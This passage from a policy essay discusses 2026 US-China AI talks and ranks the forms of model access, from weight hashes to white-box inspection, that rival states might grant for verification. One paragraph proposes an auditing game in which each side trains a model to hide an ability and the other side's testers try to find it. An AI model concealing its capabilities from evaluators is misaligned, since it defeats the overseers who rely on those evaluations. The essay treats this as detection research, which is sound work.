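The two governments are at a much earlier stage than these proposals describe. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they announced regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI. China calls them the AI dialogue, though its foreign ministry said it respected the American wording (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

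Neither statement mentions inspecting models. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next round was due by November. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He was speaking before a meeting between Trump and Xi at a summit in Shenzhen planned for 18 and 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

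Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to notify each other of incidents, but not to cooperate on technical work or agree on comprehensive rules. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

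Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consultancy, pointed out that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Inspections under a halt would also require domestic law first, because a government can't promise a rival access to a company's model if it has no power to demand that access itself. CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements.

Exchanging testing methods could still be useful for certificates. Each country could take an open-weight model, train it to hide an ability, and challenge the other's testers to find it. This would be an international version of the auditing game with Cedar and Oak, and it wouldn't expose anyone's private weights or data. The participants would reveal something about how they hide and detect abilities, so they might hold back their best methods. But they would learn whether they could agree on a result,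 which they need to know before either relies on the other's certificate.

### Which access a rival would probably grant

The closest precedents for such inspections involve telephone equipment and missiles, so any ranking of what a rival would allow is a matter of judgement. The ranking also depends on the model. The table orders forms of access by how likely the host would be to allow them, starting with the most likely.

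| Rank | Closed commercial model | Open-weight model | Military model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hashes of weights and training records | Full use of the weights, already public | Monitoring of declared chips from outside |
| 2 | Black-box queries | Hashes of training records | Hashes of weights |
| 3 | Fine-tuning by the host, with scores only | Samples of training records | A sealed test with a pass or a fail |
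| 4 | White-box access on a machine both sides trust | All training records | Black-box queries |
| 5 | Training records | – | White-box access or training records |

For closed commercial models, hashes come first because they reveal none of the contents and are very easy to produce. A developer might still object that a regular series of hashes shows when and how often it trains models.

Queries come next because companies already sell answers to customers. Google let Singapore's institute put secret questions to a Gemini model, which is encouraging, although Singapore isn't a rival of the United States in the way China is. Fear of distillation could push queries lower in the ranking. Limiting questions inside the declared domain would help. A Chinese company that already serves foreign customers would have less to lose than an American one that bars Chinese users.

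Fine-tuning by the host ranks third because the inspector would receive only scores. The host might accept this arrangement more readily than the inspector, which would have to rely on a rival to train the model properly and would reveal to the host which subjects it suspects.

White-box access on a shared machine would solve the inspector's problem, but the host would have to bring its weights within reach of a foreign intelligence service. Enclaves could reduce that risk if both states trusted the chips, which they may not. One reason to rank this kind of access higher is that a company that can't use its model without a certificate has a strong incentive to cooperate. Huawei, for example, opened its source code to British inspectors for the sake of sales.

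Training records are last because a competitor could learn from them how to build the next model as well as this one. They may also contain evidence of distillation. Fine-tuning access could arguably be last instead, since OpenAI agreed to show Apollo Research training data but didn't clearly allow it to fine-tune models. But OpenAI can enforce its contract with Apollo, while no court could stop a foreign government from using a training method it had learned. A host might be more willing to let an enclave search the records and report a count than to show them to inspectors.

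An open-weight developer has already given access to everything except the training records. It has less to protect than a closed developer, so it might agree to show samples of those records, especially if it wanted to answer accusations of copying. But the records may be its only remaining valuable secret. It is more likely to share samples than the full records because samples reveal far less.

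The order of preference changes for a military model because its performance is often the secret. Answers from a model that recognises submarines by their sound would show an enemy which submarines the model can't detect. A sealed test on programming and English would reveal much less, so a military host should prefer it to open queries. The inspector would have trouble confirming that the sealed machine contained the real submarine model, since checking its accuracy would expose the same secret. Hashes would help only if the inspector could compare them with hashes of the model in service.

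Of these options, monitoring chips from outside would be the easiest for both countries to accept because it doesn't require access to the model. But it could still reveal where the military does its computing and how much it uses. New START never allowed full inspection of the warheads themselves, and Russia rejected more intrusive checks in 2020, so either country would most likely refuse any request involving a military model.

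States may also disagree about which models are military. The House committee devotes an annex to Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is a commercial model with public weights, but Beijing could classify the records of a later model as a military secret. Washington could do the same with a model that an American company supplies to the armed forces. If secrecy earned an exemption, both governments would have a reason to classify more models. A safer rule would give no exemption to a model that inspectors can't examine. The armed forces could then keep their narrow models secret as long as they trained them below the general limit.
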